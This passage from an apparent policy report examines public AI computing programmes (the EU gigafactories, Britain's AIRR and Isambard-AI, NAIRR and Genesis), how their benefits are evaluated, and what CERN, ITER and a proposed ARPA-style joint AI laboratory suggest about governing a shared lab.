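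The companies may not keep up this pace. Growth in new capacity has already slowed from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projects that in 2026 the large companies' capital spending will exceed the cash their businesses generate, so they will increasingly need lenders and investors to pay for new sites. A sharp fall in investment would make chips cheaper and help a patient public buyer. But it might also reduce tax revenues, and a finance minister would find it awkward to begin a €30 billion programme just as private investors were leaving.

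### The EU's gigafactories

The European Commission has made the largest public attempt to narrow the gap. On 30 July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", computing sites meant to let Europe train frontier models without depending on the United States. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that each would have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips and about four times the power of the EU's largest existing data centres. In 2024 the EU's eight shared supercomputers together had about 32,000 AI chips.

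The EU and its member states would provide about €10 billion, and the Commission hopes that private investors will add €20 billion. Only about €1 billion was committed when bidding opened. At CFG's prices, which include buildings and cooling, that €1 billion would pay for about 16,000 chips, or a sixth of one site.

Even the full €30 billion may not be enough for seven sites. CFG's estimates imply about €61,000 of capital per chip, so seven sites with 100,000 chips each would cost €43 billion, and €30 billion would pay for nearly five. Prices may have fallen since 2024, and the tender says "up to" seven, but the Commission may have to choose between fewer sites, cheaper chips and a larger private share. Investors who provide most of the money will expect to sell most of the computing time, which would leave less for public research.

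The chips will be American, so the sites, like CFG's laboratory, would reduce Europe's dependence on American cloud companies but not on American hardware.

No gigafactory is operating yet. The Commission wants them to start by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026). Meanwhile, Europe is adding ordinary supercomputers. EuroHPC JU, which buys them, reports in *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) that the fastest, JUPITER, ranked fifth in the world in November. Alice Recoque, the second European machine able to do 10^18 operations a second, will arrive in 2027.

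A gigafactory would be a real improvement on these. With chips like the ones CFG wanted, one site could repeat the Grok 4 run in about two months. But Grok 4 will be three years old by mid-2028, and if training compute kept growing fivefold a year, a frontier run would then be 125 times larger and take the same site nearly 20 years. Epoch AI thinks growth could slow after 2027, because developers will no longer gain from making runs longer, but it would have to slow a great deal for one gigafactory to catch up. All seven gigafactories together would equal about 1.8 million H100s, around half of what Epoch AI projects for a single Meta site at the start of 2028. Newer chips would improve that ratio, but Meta can also buy them.

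### How much parity matters

On these numbers, a public laboratory could reach the frontier only if its budget were similar to a leading company's and grew about as fast. No government has offered such a budget. Whether this is a serious problem depends on what the laboratory is for, and many of its users would never notice the gap in computing power.

Olson asked Simon McIntosh-Smith, who runs the centre that operates Isambard-AI, about the gap. "You can still build something that's good enough," he replied. A British start-up called Cosine is training a language model there for banks, phone companies and weapons manufacturers, which could run it on their own servers. A bank that wants summaries of its internal reports gains little from a model that can also solve advanced mathematics problems.

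"Good enough" performance also becomes cheaper every year. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of doctoral-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall, which is much faster than the average. At the average rate, a task that takes all of a laboratory's machine time today would take about 8 percent next year.

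That average is for the cost of using models, which falls faster than the cost of training them. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, training a model as good as Grok 4 would take about 1.9 × 10^25 operations by mid-2028, which Isambard-AI could complete in about 97 days. So a laboratory of Isambard's size would be roughly three years behind the companies if it trained its own general-purpose models. It could be even further behind if its researchers didn't know the improved methods, many of which companies keep secret.

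A public laboratory could get much closer to the companies by downloading a model. In October, Epoch AI found that the best model with public weights was six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. That model is Chinese, as are many of the strongest models with public weights. A laboratory that relied on them would depend on foreign companies continuing to publish them. It could keep the models it had already downloaded, but they would become outdated.

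Falling computing costs help with any purpose that requires a fixed level of ability. A cancer researcher who needs a model of a certain quality can get it more cheaply each year, whatever the companies have built. But falling costs do not help a laboratory get ahead of others. A joint laboratory that wants to slow a race needs a lead over its rivals, who also benefit from cheaper computing.

| Purpose | What it needs | Would a machine of Isambard's size be enough? |
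|---|---|---|
| Gain a lead large enough to slow a race | Frontier training runs, repeatedly | No |
| Make Europe a frontier developer | Frontier training runs, repeatedly | No |
| Study problems that appear only while training the largest models | A frontier training run, or a place inside a company during one | No |
| Test the newest models for dangerous abilities | Access to a frontier model | Yes, if the developer runs the model |
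| Give academics the strongest available AI | Access to a frontier model | No; they need a licence or a subscription |
| Test how one ingredient of training affects a model | Neither | Yes, for small and medium-sized models |
| Build models for proteins, pollution or Welsh | Neither | Usually |
| Keep a usable model in case foreign companies withdraw theirs | Neither, if an older model will do | Yes |

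Only the top three purposes involve a frontier training run, and they belong mostly to the joint frontier laboratory. The objection that governments cannot match the companies' spending is nearly decisive against a laboratory that promises to serve any of these purposes on a budget like CFG's, but it is weak against a computing service.

Some purposes require access to a frontier model, which depends on a company's permission and sometimes on another government's. A government can spend a lot on chips without getting any closer to that access. In June 2026 the White House briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's advanced models. A larger Isambard would not have restored access to either, although it could have run a weaker substitute for more people. A testing body outside the United States has more reason to negotiate guaranteed access than to buy a bigger machine.

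## What existing shared facilities have delivered, and to whom

A shared facility far smaller than the companies' sites can still be worth its price if researchers use it for work they could not have done without it. The best evidence comes from Britain, because its government hired consultants to evaluate the AI Research Resource (AIRR). The evidence on the two American programmes, NAIRR and the Genesis Mission, is mostly counts of projects and dollars.

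### The British evaluation

In February 2025, five months before Isambard-AI's formal launch, the British government hired London Economics, a consultancy, to evaluate the £250 million programme. The contract price was £265,224, about 0.1% of that amount. Contracts Finder (2025), a government procurement site, lists the aims that London Economics had to check: better public access to compute, more scientific output, a skilled AI workforce, wider adoption of AI, and safer AI.

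The contract ended in March 2026, so London Economics could observe the full Isambard-AI for about eight months. The government published the results that November as a "baseline" evaluation, which records the early position for later studies to compare against.

Salmon reports that London Economics judged the first stage a clear success and called the speed of the set-up "remarkable". Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. About two-fifths of all users said access had led to new innovations, products or services, and the vast majority said the benefits outweighed the time and resources needed to get it. London Economics also found that the people running the machines had gained skills, and that universities and companies were working together more easily.

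The finding about speed is the firmest, since anyone can check when the machines opened. The projects average just under ten per participating university, but Britain has well over 100 universities, so most had none in this period. Some of those do little research that needs a supercomputer. Others may have applied for computing time and failed to get it, or never applied, and the project count does not distinguish between these groups.

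The two-fifths figure is much weaker evidence. Users were judging their own work, and many will want more free machine time from the same programme. "Innovations, products or services" could also cover both a minor software tool and a new medical test. But eight months is a short time in research, so a low figure would not have been strong evidence against the programme either.

### What users would have done without the machines

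London Economics surveyed people who had used AIRR. Their answers are a good way to learn whether the application form is burdensome, but cannot show how much of their work depended on the machines.

A survey of a facility's users can't show how much difference access made, because it leaves out the groups that were turned away. Suppose 200 equally good research groups apply for computing time and 100 get it. A year later, 40 of the successful groups have produced something new. If 35 of the rejected groups have too, perhaps by renting cloud chips or using a smaller model, access made the difference for only about five groups. If none of the rejected groups has, it made the difference for all 40. In both cases, the survey would find that two-fifths of users had produced something new.

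The evaluators could ask users what they would have done without the facility, but users would be guessing, and they have an obvious reason to say the project would have been impossible.

Demand for Isambard-AI now makes a better comparison possible. The University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* reports that every call for access has been oversubscribed, so evaluators could follow up both the applicants who narrowly succeeded and those who narrowly failed, whose proposals should be of similar quality. A lottery among borderline applicants would be better still, because only chance would determine who received access.

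If 40 percent of successful groups and 30 percent of rejected ones produced something new, such a study would need about 360 groups of each kind to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards. If only 20 percent of the rejected groups did, about 80 of each would be enough. Evaluators could reach those numbers by pooling several calls for applications, and following up a few hundred applicants would cost very little compared with the machines.

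### Six pounds for every pound

The government's companion report on the economic returns of Britain's AI compute investments gives a central estimate of £6 for every £1 of public spending, according to Salmon. The estimate covers those investments more broadly, so it is not a return measured on Isambard-AI and Dawn.

Economists usually estimate a facility's return on public spending by adding up the benefits from its projects, such as new sales, start-ups and better-trained staff. Where they cannot observe a benefit, they often use a multiplier from earlier studies of how public research spending raises productivity. They then subtract whatever would have happened without the facility and divide the result by the public cost. The subtraction can change the estimate more than any other step, and a survey of users provides little evidence of what would have happened without the facility.

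If a machine costs the public £100 million and its users' projects are worth £1 billion, the return depends on how much of that £1 billion would have been lost without the machine.

| Share of the projects' value that depended on the machine | Return per £1 of public money |
|---|---|
| 60% | £6 |
| 30% | £3 |
| 10% | £1 |

The bottom row is reassuring for the government, because even if an estimate of £6 were six times too high, the public would still get its money back. But a minister choosing between a supercomputer and, for example, more doctoral scholarships needs to know whether the return is nearer £6 or £2.

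The government's estimate of £6 in benefits per pound also calls for caution because most of those benefits would have to be forecast. At that rate, AIRR's first £250 million would bring benefits of £1.5 billion, but Isambard-AI had been in full service for only about 16 months when the estimate was published.

London Economics has also valued ARCHER2, an older general scientific computer in Edinburgh with a longer record. *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK's national supercomputer* (2026) puts its benefits at more than £4.2 billion over five years, or £8.30 per £1 of public funding. More of the period had passed when London Economics made this estimate than when it valued the newer machine. But it still had to judge which discoveries and sales depended on ARCHER2, so the higher figure does not show that ARCHER2 was the better purchase.

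### From spare capacity to a full machine

London Economics found that AIRR had enough capacity to meet demand during the period it studied. By 2026, however, the full Isambard-AI was "regularly hitting capacity", according to a presentation by its operator, the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (2026).

The first part of Isambard-AI, with 168 chips, was lightly used. The University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*, written shortly before the full machine opened, reports that almost 60 projects had used about 100,000 chip-hours since the start of 2025. The 168 chips could have supplied that many chip-hours in about 25 days.

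The next 5,280 chips filled up faster than their operators expected. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users by the machine's first anniversary in July 2026. "Demand was pent up," said Simon McIntosh-Smith, the centre's director. London Economics also noted that the system's capacity already seemed to be limiting some signs of demand, especially because Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund, had begun giving start-ups time on the machines.

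A call for applications can be oversubscribed even when a machine has idle chips. If UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder, offers 5 million chip-hours in one call and receives requests for 15 million, it has to turn most of them down, regardless of how busy the machine has been. Applicants also have little reason to ask for less than they might need, because the time is free.

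UKRI has tried to stop people from hoarding computing time. Under its Innovator route for larger projects, it held back part of each award until the team had shown that its plan worked, for example by using at least 10,000 chip-hours. For beginners, it sets a three-month deadline and will not postpone the start date after making an award. These rules could be hard on a small group whose only programmer falls ill in the second month, although UKRI allows extensions in exceptional cases.

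Kanishka Narayan, a science minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that the government would invest up to £2 billion in public computing by 2030 (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The money is for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh and the twentyfold expansion of AIRR. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* puts the extra spending on the expansion at £1 billion.

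That is four times the original £250 million to add 19 times the original capacity, so each unit of computing would have to cost about a fifth of what it did. If the computing a given sum buys keeps rising by 35 percent a year, as Epoch AI has found, prices will take about five years to fall that far. The government can keep its promise on this budget only if it buys much of the new capacity near the end of the decade, so researchers who can't get time now may have a long wait.

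### Who gets time on AIRR

UKRI divides applicants by project size and type of organisation. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three current application routes. The government also ran the Innovator route until January 2026.

| Route | Who can apply | Chip-hours | Time to use them | Equivalent in chips running non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, companies and other British organisations | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Up to 5 |
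| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized British organisations | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | Up to 9 |
| Innovator (closed) | Teams from universities, companies and other organisations | 50,000–150,000 | 6 months | 11–34 |
| AI Open Access | Anyone whose work fits the government's science priorities | 50,000–1,400,000 | 6 or 12 months | 6–320 |

A Gateway award is useful even to the typical academic in the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, who already had four chips, because a shared machine lets a team use many chips at once. The original training run for Pythia-1B, a small open language model, took about 4,600 chip-hours on older chips. One Gateway award could cover two such runs, enough for a controlled comparison, and the team could finish them in days instead of weeks.

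Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips can supply about 48 million chip-hours a year, and 34 projects with the maximum AI Open Access award would use all of them. If the machine runs constantly for five years, its £225 million price comes to about 94 pence per chip-hour. At that rate, a Gateway award is worth about £9,400 and the largest Open Access award about £1.3 million, so deciding who gets the largest awards is much like deciding who gets large research grants.

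The number of projects is therefore a poor guide to who gets most of the machine's computing time. Suppose 900 of Isambard-AI's first 1,000 projects had Gateway awards. Together they could have used at most 9 million chip-hours, less than a fifth of a year's capacity, leaving the rest for the other 100.

The split between universities and companies is also uncertain, because neither London Economics' headline results nor Bristol's anniversary figures give the chip-hours each type of organisation used. Dividing the 414 university projects by Bristol's total of about 1,000 would not give the universities' share, since the first figure covers the whole of AIRR's early period and the second covers one machine over a different year.

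Sovereign AI chooses projects separately from UKRI. For the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity*, a call that closed in July 2025, applicants had to show ambition or an opportunity that would not exist without Isambard-AI. The selectors also considered whether applicants had done frontier AI research on chips like Isambard-AI's before, and whether a lack of compute was holding them back more than a lack of expertise.

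Those criteria make sense for a new machine, because experienced teams waste less time. But they favour people who have already had access to chips, although public computing exists largely for those who haven't. The Gateway route partly makes up for this by letting first-time users build a record. Figures on how many Gateway users go on to win large awards would be among the most useful UKRI could publish.

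Companies contribute less to AIRR than to the American programmes. The UK government lists AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia as partners, but they make the chips and computers that AIRR uses. HPE supplied Isambard-AI, and Britain paid for it. A company cannot easily withdraw a machine it has sold, which is an advantage over donated cloud credits.

### A demand forecast that does not add up

The government also commissioned the Technopolis forecast that British demand for computing will grow from 33–40 billion H100-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031, but both figures are hard to believe.

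According to Salmon, Technopolis also estimated that national facilities meet about 15 percent of current demand, or about 5 billion of the 33 billion hours. Isambard-AI can supply 48 million hours a year, and Dawn's 1,024 chips could add at most 9 million, even if each were as fast as an H100. If the estimate were right, national facilities would be providing nearly 90 times as many hours as their two main AI systems can, and other public supercomputers could not fill a gap that large.

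Perhaps the 15 percent counts users instead of hours, the total includes computing that people want but don't have, or someone made a mistake with the units. If the 15 percent refers to hours, and the two machines supply most of it, total demand would be around 380 million H100-hours a year. About 43,000 chips running constantly would supply that, which is a far more plausible number for Britain.

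Electricity use is another check. An H100 uses roughly one kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling. Supplying 1.1 trillion hours would take about 126 million H100s, which would draw 126 gigawatts, more than three times Britain's average electricity use. Chips will become more efficient, but even after a tenfold improvement, AI would use over a third as much electricity as Britain does now.

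The evidence behind the forecast also has limits. *UK High-Performance Computing for AI* is a survey of users by Technopolis and London Economics. To find respondents, the technology trade association techUK circulated a *Call for input*, which was open to anyone who used high-performance computers or expected to. People who need more computing are the most likely to complete a 20-minute form about it.

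An official estimate based on electricity is much lower, though it covers only the public sector. DSIT's *Compute Evidence Annex*, from what was then the British science department, says that the public sector could need 0.2 gigawatts by 2030, or 20 times the combined capacity of Isambard-AI and Dawn. The government had already promised to expand AIRR by the same factor. Healthcare applications and complex modelling account for much of the growth, so the estimate is not a forecast of demand from AIRR's users. The demand projections also come directly from a model by the consultancy McKinsey rather than from a new measurement, according to the version of the annex corrected in April 2026.

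The Technopolis study is more useful on who wants AI computing. Technopolis searched five years of academic publications for signs of AI use and found the fastest growth, more than 200 percent, in the arts and humanities. These fields probably started from a low level, and the research behind a paper that mentions AI may not have needed any chips. Still, if interest is spreading that widely, a service that reserves its biggest awards for science priorities will disappoint more and more applicants.

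AIRR's rejected applications are probably better evidence for planning than any of these forecasts. UKRI could publish how many chip-hours reviewers considered worth funding but AIRR could not supply. That figure would leave out people who never applied, but it would also exclude much of the overoptimism about demand.

### NAIRR's 800 projects

The NAIRR pilot has supported more than 800 projects since January 2024. Researchers submit proposals, and the programme matches each successful one with a machine, cloud credits or a model that a government agency or company has offered.

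Isambard-AI alone supported about 1,000 projects in a year, in Britain, which has a fifth of America's population. The comparison is unfair to NAIRR in one respect, because American researchers can also apply for time on many other public supercomputers. "Project" may also mean different things in the two programmes, since a researcher who spends a month querying a company's model and a team that trains its own could each count as one.

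The new operations centre's award of $35 million over five years comes to $7 million a year. If NAIRR supported 400 projects annually, coordination and support would cost $17,500 per project, not including chips. That could be worthwhile if it helps beginners get started, since free credits are of little use to someone who cannot set up the software.

The main weakness of NAIRR's record is that nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation like Britain's. The US Congress' *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023), a bill to make NAIRR permanent, would have required its operators to set performance measures, assess the programme against them at least once a year and publish a report, but it did not become law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, introduced a new version in March 2025, but according to congress.wiki's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) it had not got past a House committee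 eight months later.

NAIRR is becoming permanent without that legislation, but NSF could adopt the bill's reporting rules voluntarily. It could start by publishing how much computing each project received, what kind of institution the project came from and which partner provided the resources. These figures would show whether NAIRR mainly serves the universities that Ahmed and Wahed found were falling behind, or the richer ones that already used most of the computing time on older national machines.

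### Genesis in its first year

The Genesis Mission drew more than 5,000 proposals and has 297 projects in its first year. If all the projects came from those proposals, Genesis accepted fewer than 6 percent. It therefore has plenty of willing scientists and can be selective.

Such a low success rate wastes applicants' time. If each proposal took its team 100 hours, teams spent about 260 working years on the 4,700 or so that were unsuccessful. Some of that work will be useful elsewhere, but a short first-stage application would reduce the waste.

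Britain's AIRR lets researchers choose their own questions through its Gateway route, whereas the Department of Energy judges Genesis projects by what they contribute to a list of national challenges. A university team can do well if its interests match the list. The number of proposals doesn't measure how many good ideas researchers dropped because they didn't fit the list.

Companies are contributing tools and credits valued at $2.4 billion, or about $8 million for each first-year project if Genesis divided them equally. The contribution may cost the companies much less than that. They can value credits at their normal prices, but supplying an extra hour of computing often costs them less, and unused credits cost them almost nothing. If researchers used 60 percent of the credits and the companies' own costs were half the normal price, the $2.4 billion contribution would cost the companies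 $720 million. Researchers who would have paid the full price still get the full value, but the government should not treat the contribution as equivalent to a $2.4 billion budget.

There is also a dispute over whether Genesis is taking money from other research, which affects how to judge its results. If Congress provides new money, the 297 projects are a gain, whatever their quality. If the department diverts money from existing grants, the projects' value is only what they produce beyond what the old grants would have produced. For example, a fusion team that loses a laboratory grant and wins a similar Genesis project is continuing much the same research under a different award.

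No one can measure that difference yet, because most scientific projects take longer than a year to produce results. Even in a decade, it will be hard to tell whether the Department of Energy has met its goal of doubling the productivity of American research in that time. The department could make this easier by recording what research in each field costs and produces now, as London Economics' baseline did for some of AIRR's benefits.

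| | AIRR | NAIRR pilot | Genesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported projects | 414 at universities in the early period; about 1,000 on Isambard-AI in its first year | More than 800 | 297 in the first year |
| Who chooses | UKRI; Sovereign AI for its own calls | A programme led by NSF | Department of Energy |
| What companies provide | Mostly hardware that the government buys | Donated computing, models and other resources | Tools and credits valued at $2.4 billion |
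| Best evidence of benefits | Survey of users and an economic estimate | Counts of projects | Counts of projects and proposals |

### How much of this was safety research

Britain and the United States both justified shared computing partly on safety grounds. When Britain announced the first phase of AIRR, its science secretary, Michelle Donelan, said the Dawn machine would "cement our place as a world-leader in AI safety" (UKRI, *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*). In the United States, the NAIRR Task Force (2023), which designed the service for Congress, expected it to help with AI auditing, testing and safety as well as science in general.

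No published figure seems to exist for the share of AIRR, NAIRR or Genesis that went to AI safety research or testing. The University of Bristol mentions frontier AI safety among the subjects that teams have studied on Isambard-AI, so the British share is above zero, but it could be 1 percent or 20 percent. Safer AI was one of the aims London Economics had to examine, but the results that drew attention were about innovation, skills and access.

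Safety research does not appear to be a top priority at present. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing describes AI Open Access, which offers the largest awards, as open to work in materials science, nuclear fusion, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technologies and AI-driven discovery. A team studying how to detect deception in language models might qualify under AI-driven discovery, but would have to argue for it. Such a team would fit even less obviously into Genesis, because that programme exists to speed up science.

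Operators could fairly easily publish the share of computing time that goes to making AI safer or testing it. Applicants could say whether either was their main purpose, reviewers could check the answer, and the operators could report the hours. Hours would be more informative than the number of projects because awards vary in size. Fifty safety teams with Gateway awards would make up 5 percent of Isambard-AI's 1,000 projects but could use only about 1 percent of its annual capacity. A single team with the largest Open Access award could use almost 3 percent.

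The operators would also have to decide what counts as safety research. Work that stops a medical model from missing tumours makes that model safer, but it has little to do with preventing AI agents from attacking computer networks. A useful report would separate the two, because otherwise officials could inflate the safety share by widening the definition.

Even a large share would show only that people had worked on safety. AIRR's record is good evidence that Britain quickly gave thousands of people access to a large machine. Its effect on safety is harder to measure, because nobody can count the accidents that did not happen. Evaluators could come closer by tracing what became of the work. They could check whether AISI or another testing body used a test that researchers created on Isambard-AI, whether a developer fixed a fault the researchers found, or whether a safeguard they designed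 ended up in a model that the public uses.

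## How a shared laboratory would be governed, and what CERN and ITER show

One government owns Isambard-AI and another leads NAIRR and Genesis, so a minister or an agency head can settle most disputes about them. A laboratory belonging to 20 countries would have nobody with that authority, so its members would have to agree in advance on who votes, who appoints the director, who may see the model weights, what the laboratory publishes and who can stop a project. CERN and ITER both run on agreements of this kind, but the terms are very different.

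### How CERN came about

CERN's official history begins in December 1949, when a French official read out a proposal by the physicist Louis de Broglie for a laboratory shared by several countries. In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed a resolution to UNESCO, the United Nations organisation for education, science and culture, to encourage regional laboratories. Eleven countries signed a first agreement in 1952. Twelve then negotiated a convention and finished ratifying it in 1954.

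Konrad Seifert hopes for an AI version of CERN, and his essay gives most of the credit for the original to the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi. Amaldi had watched Italy's best physicists leave for America and thought only a very large project would stop them. In 1946 he turned down a professorship in Chicago because the secrecy of research there shocked him. After the UNESCO resolution, he and a French colleague, Pierre Auger, toured Europe to win over governments. The British wondered what else they could do with the money, and Niels Bohr in Copenhagen had his own plans.

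Seifert thinks the United States had strategic reasons to help create CERN. It wanted West Germany inside a stable western Europe and wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. A big accelerator laboratory without reactors would serve both aims, and American physicists could use its discoveries. Seifert also thinks the Americans stayed in the background so that the French would treat the project as their own. Seifert calls the essay a patchwork of inferences from about 20 hours of research, so these motives are much less certain than the dates.

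If Seifert is right, CERN had a powerful sponsor that wanted other countries to have the laboratory and didn't ask to run it. No joint AI laboratory has such a sponsor. The United States is the obvious candidate because its companies lead the field, but its treatment of allies in June 2026 suggests that it would rather control access itself.

### How CERN runs

In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (2024), the American law professor Frazier attributes much of CERN's success to its rules. Frazier is sympathetic to international AI research but doubts that governments could copy those rules.

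Each member country sends two people to CERN's council, usually a science administrator and a leading scientist, and they share one vote. The rules allow majority decisions, but the council tries to reach consensus and usually does. It appoints a director-general, normally for five years, and chooses the successor a year before the handover. The system survived as membership grew from 12 countries to 23, even though Germany, the largest contributor, pays about a fifth of the budget and has only one vote.

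A country's contribution to CERN depends on its average national income over three years and on which programmes it joins. No member is entitled to a "fair return", meaning contracts for its own companies in proportion to what it pays. Frazier notes that some members pay from their foreign-policy budgets, which politicians cut less often than science budgets. Several early members closed their own physics laboratories and sent the staff and money to CERN.

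The founding convention limits CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". It bars work for military purposes and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available.

Scientists, mostly from universities, propose CERN's experiments. A committee of other scientists reviews each design and makes a recommendation, and a research board under the director-general decides. In 1992, three groups submitted plans for a large general-purpose detector at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's biggest machine. The committee backed two, ATLAS and CMS. The two teams built different instruments and analysed their data separately, and in July 2012 both reported the particle now known as the Higgs boson. Governments decided how much to spend on the collider but did not choose between the detectors. At Isambard-AI, by contrast, officials rank applications by quality and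 also check them against government priorities, according to Olson.

### ITER's divided contributions

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. Its seven members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States, which signed their agreement in 2006. The EU, as host, pays about 45 percent of the construction cost, and the others pay about 9 percent each.

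Members provide most of this as reactor parts, which their own companies make and which are then shipped to France. Governments prefer to spend at home, and every member wanted its industry to learn how to build a fusion reactor. As a result, parts that must fit together closely come from factories on different continents. Europe and Japan split the manufacture of the 18 main magnet coils, and Europe and South Korea split that of the nine steel sectors of the chamber that will hold the fuel. In 2022 ITER disclosed that the edges of some sectors were the wrong shape and that cooling pipes on another component had cracked. The repairs halted much of the assembly.

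The arrangement also weakened the director-general. A design change could cost one member a great deal, and the director-general could not make that member's national agency pay. In 2015, nine years after the agreement, a new director-general obtained a reserve fund for such changes.

ITER's members originally expected to spend about €5 billion on construction and to switch the reactor on in 2016. The plan announced in 2024 moved the start of research to 2034, and by then cost estimates had passed €20 billion. Nobody knows the exact total, because members don't have to disclose what their parts cost them. Dividing the work among members explains only some of the delay and extra cost, since fusion is very difficult and the pandemic slowed the factories. But it does make delay more likely. If seven members each had an independent 90 percent chance of delivering on time, the chance that all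 seven would do so would be 0.9^7, or 48 percent.

Such delays would harm an AI laboratory even more. At the rate the largest AI sites are growing, a machine that opened a year late would be less than a third as large, relative to those sites, as its founders had planned. A joint laboratory should therefore collect cash from its members and place one order for its main cluster, even if members would rather supply the buildings, cooling or software themselves.

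ITER has been better than CERN at keeping rivals together. Russia remained a member and kept delivering parts after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Members that make irreplaceable parts are hard to expel, and they get something tangible from staying. ITER may be a more useful precedent than CERN for a laboratory that hopes to include both the United States and China, because CERN's founders were neighbours with similar aims.

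### Where AI differs from particle physics

CERN has equipment that no other laboratory can offer. Its Large Hadron Collider, which started up in 2008, is still the world's most powerful collider, so physicists who want the highest energies have to go there. In 1992 the US House of Representatives voted to stop funding an American rival, the Superconducting Super Collider. Frazier suggests this was partly because CERN was working on a similar machine at nearly one-eighth of the cost.

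In AI, several companies each pay for their own frontier clusters, and a researcher who dislikes the joint laboratory's rules can take a higher-paid job at one of them. AI equipment also wears out or becomes obsolete much faster than a collider. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) puts the average life of AI chips at four years and notes that CERN's members commit for at least seven. Seven years is a small part of a collider's life, but members of an AI laboratory who made the same commitment would have to buy a second set of chips before it expired.

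CERN's research also had little commercial value, so its members avoided arguments over revenue. Its most commercially valuable by-product was probably the World Wide Web, and CERN gave the software away in 1993. A frontier model could earn billions, and CFG wants its proposed laboratory to license models to companies and possibly share the profits among members. That would help with the budget but cause the arguments CERN avoided. CERN's ban on military work would also be hard to copy. Frazier considers the link between particle collisions and weapons very weak, whereas a model that finds flaws in software is useful to any army.

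The physicists also agreed on what they were trying to find out. Frazier thinks even a laboratory limited to AI risk would struggle to define its task. It could only evaluate models that companies submit, or also develop ways to make them safer, and each added task might make some members less willing to share staff and data.

AI has open scientific questions that resemble CERN's. Nobody can fully explain how a large model arrives at an answer, and a good explanation would help every country without giving any of them a product to sell. Contucci and colleagues propose a European centre for this kind of research. CERN is a fairly good comparison for such a centre, or for a shared computing service, but a poor one for a laboratory that trains frontier models, because that laboratory would own something commercially and militarily valuable that several companies could also build.

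### A panel instead of a laboratory

Frazier concludes that an exact copy of CERN is unlikely to work and prefers something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Experts nominated by governments and other organisations review published research for the IPCC and write a joint assessment. The IPCC does no research of its own. For one part of its fifth assessment, 659 experts reviewed the first draft, and 800 experts and 26 governments commented on the second. The full assessment drew more than 142,000 comments. The process is slow, but governments that took part find it harder to dismiss the result.

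A panel like the IPCC needs no chips and suits a field whose experts work in many places. But Frazier admits that the IPCC's finances are a warning. About 25 countries fund it voluntarily, and in 2017 the United States withdrew $2 million, nearly half of the panel's annual operating expenses. Its assessments appear six or seven years apart, and its unpaid authors describe the work as intense and unsustainable. An AI panel would have to pay its experts and report far more often.

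Frazier also doesn't resolve how a panel would get access to confidential evidence. Climate scientists publish most of the evidence the IPCC needs, but some of the best evidence about AI risk is in company files, like the material Anthropic redacted from METR's November study. A panel that could read only the public version would base its consensus on incomplete evidence. Its summaries of a testing body's work could be very useful to governments, but they could not replace the tests.

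### The Centre for Future Generations' design

CFG accepts that an AI laboratory can't simply copy CERN. Its blueprint borrows the research structure of the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the American defence research agency now called DARPA, which gives talented programme directors money and freedom to pursue risky ideas for a limited time.

A would-be director first spends three months refining a plan with a panel of independent experts. If the laboratory's leaders approve it, the director can award grants, hire people and choose partners with little interference for five to seven years. Outside reviewers check progress at agreed milestones. Separate "systems engineers" look for practical uses and connect programmes that would otherwise work separately. For example, they might introduce a team designing an algorithm to one that could build the unusual chip the algorithm needs.

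Politicians, one from each member country, would oversee the laboratory. They would appoint the executive director, set strategy and approve major decisions to scale up or release a model. CFG prefers politicians to scientists in this role because it expects governments to seek influence over AI anyway and thinks they should do so openly. The executive director would run daily operations and could appoint or dismiss the other senior managers. Companies could advise but not vote.

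| Choice | CERN | ITER | CFG's laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Member countries, one vote each | Members; unanimity on the biggest questions, votes weighted by contribution on others | Member countries, with votes partly weighted by investment |
| Who appoints the head | The council | The council | The political board |
| Who sees the technology | Nearly everyone | All members | Depends on security level and membership |
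| What it publishes | All scientific results | Most research results | Most results, with exceptions for security |
| Who can stop a project | The director-general's research board, or the council by refusing money | In practice, any member that stops delivering parts | The laboratory's leaders or the political board |

The laboratory would be a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body that can accept public and private money, set its own salaries and include countries outside the EU. CFG rejects a treaty organisation like CERN as too slow to set up. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that buys Europe's supercomputers, began work ten months after the Commission proposed it, while CERN's founders needed more than four years. But EuroHPC imposed restrictive hiring conditions on itself and struggled to recruit, reaching only 36 employees by the end of 2023. The proposed laboratory would need 3,000,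 so it would have to avoid such conditions from the start.

CFG also wants the founders to agree in advance on how the rules will change. They would list warning signs, such as a model becoming dangerously good at hacking, and the extra checks each would trigger. This is one of the better ideas in the blueprint, because members can agree on strict rules more easily before they know whose projects the rules will delay.

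### Two levels of security

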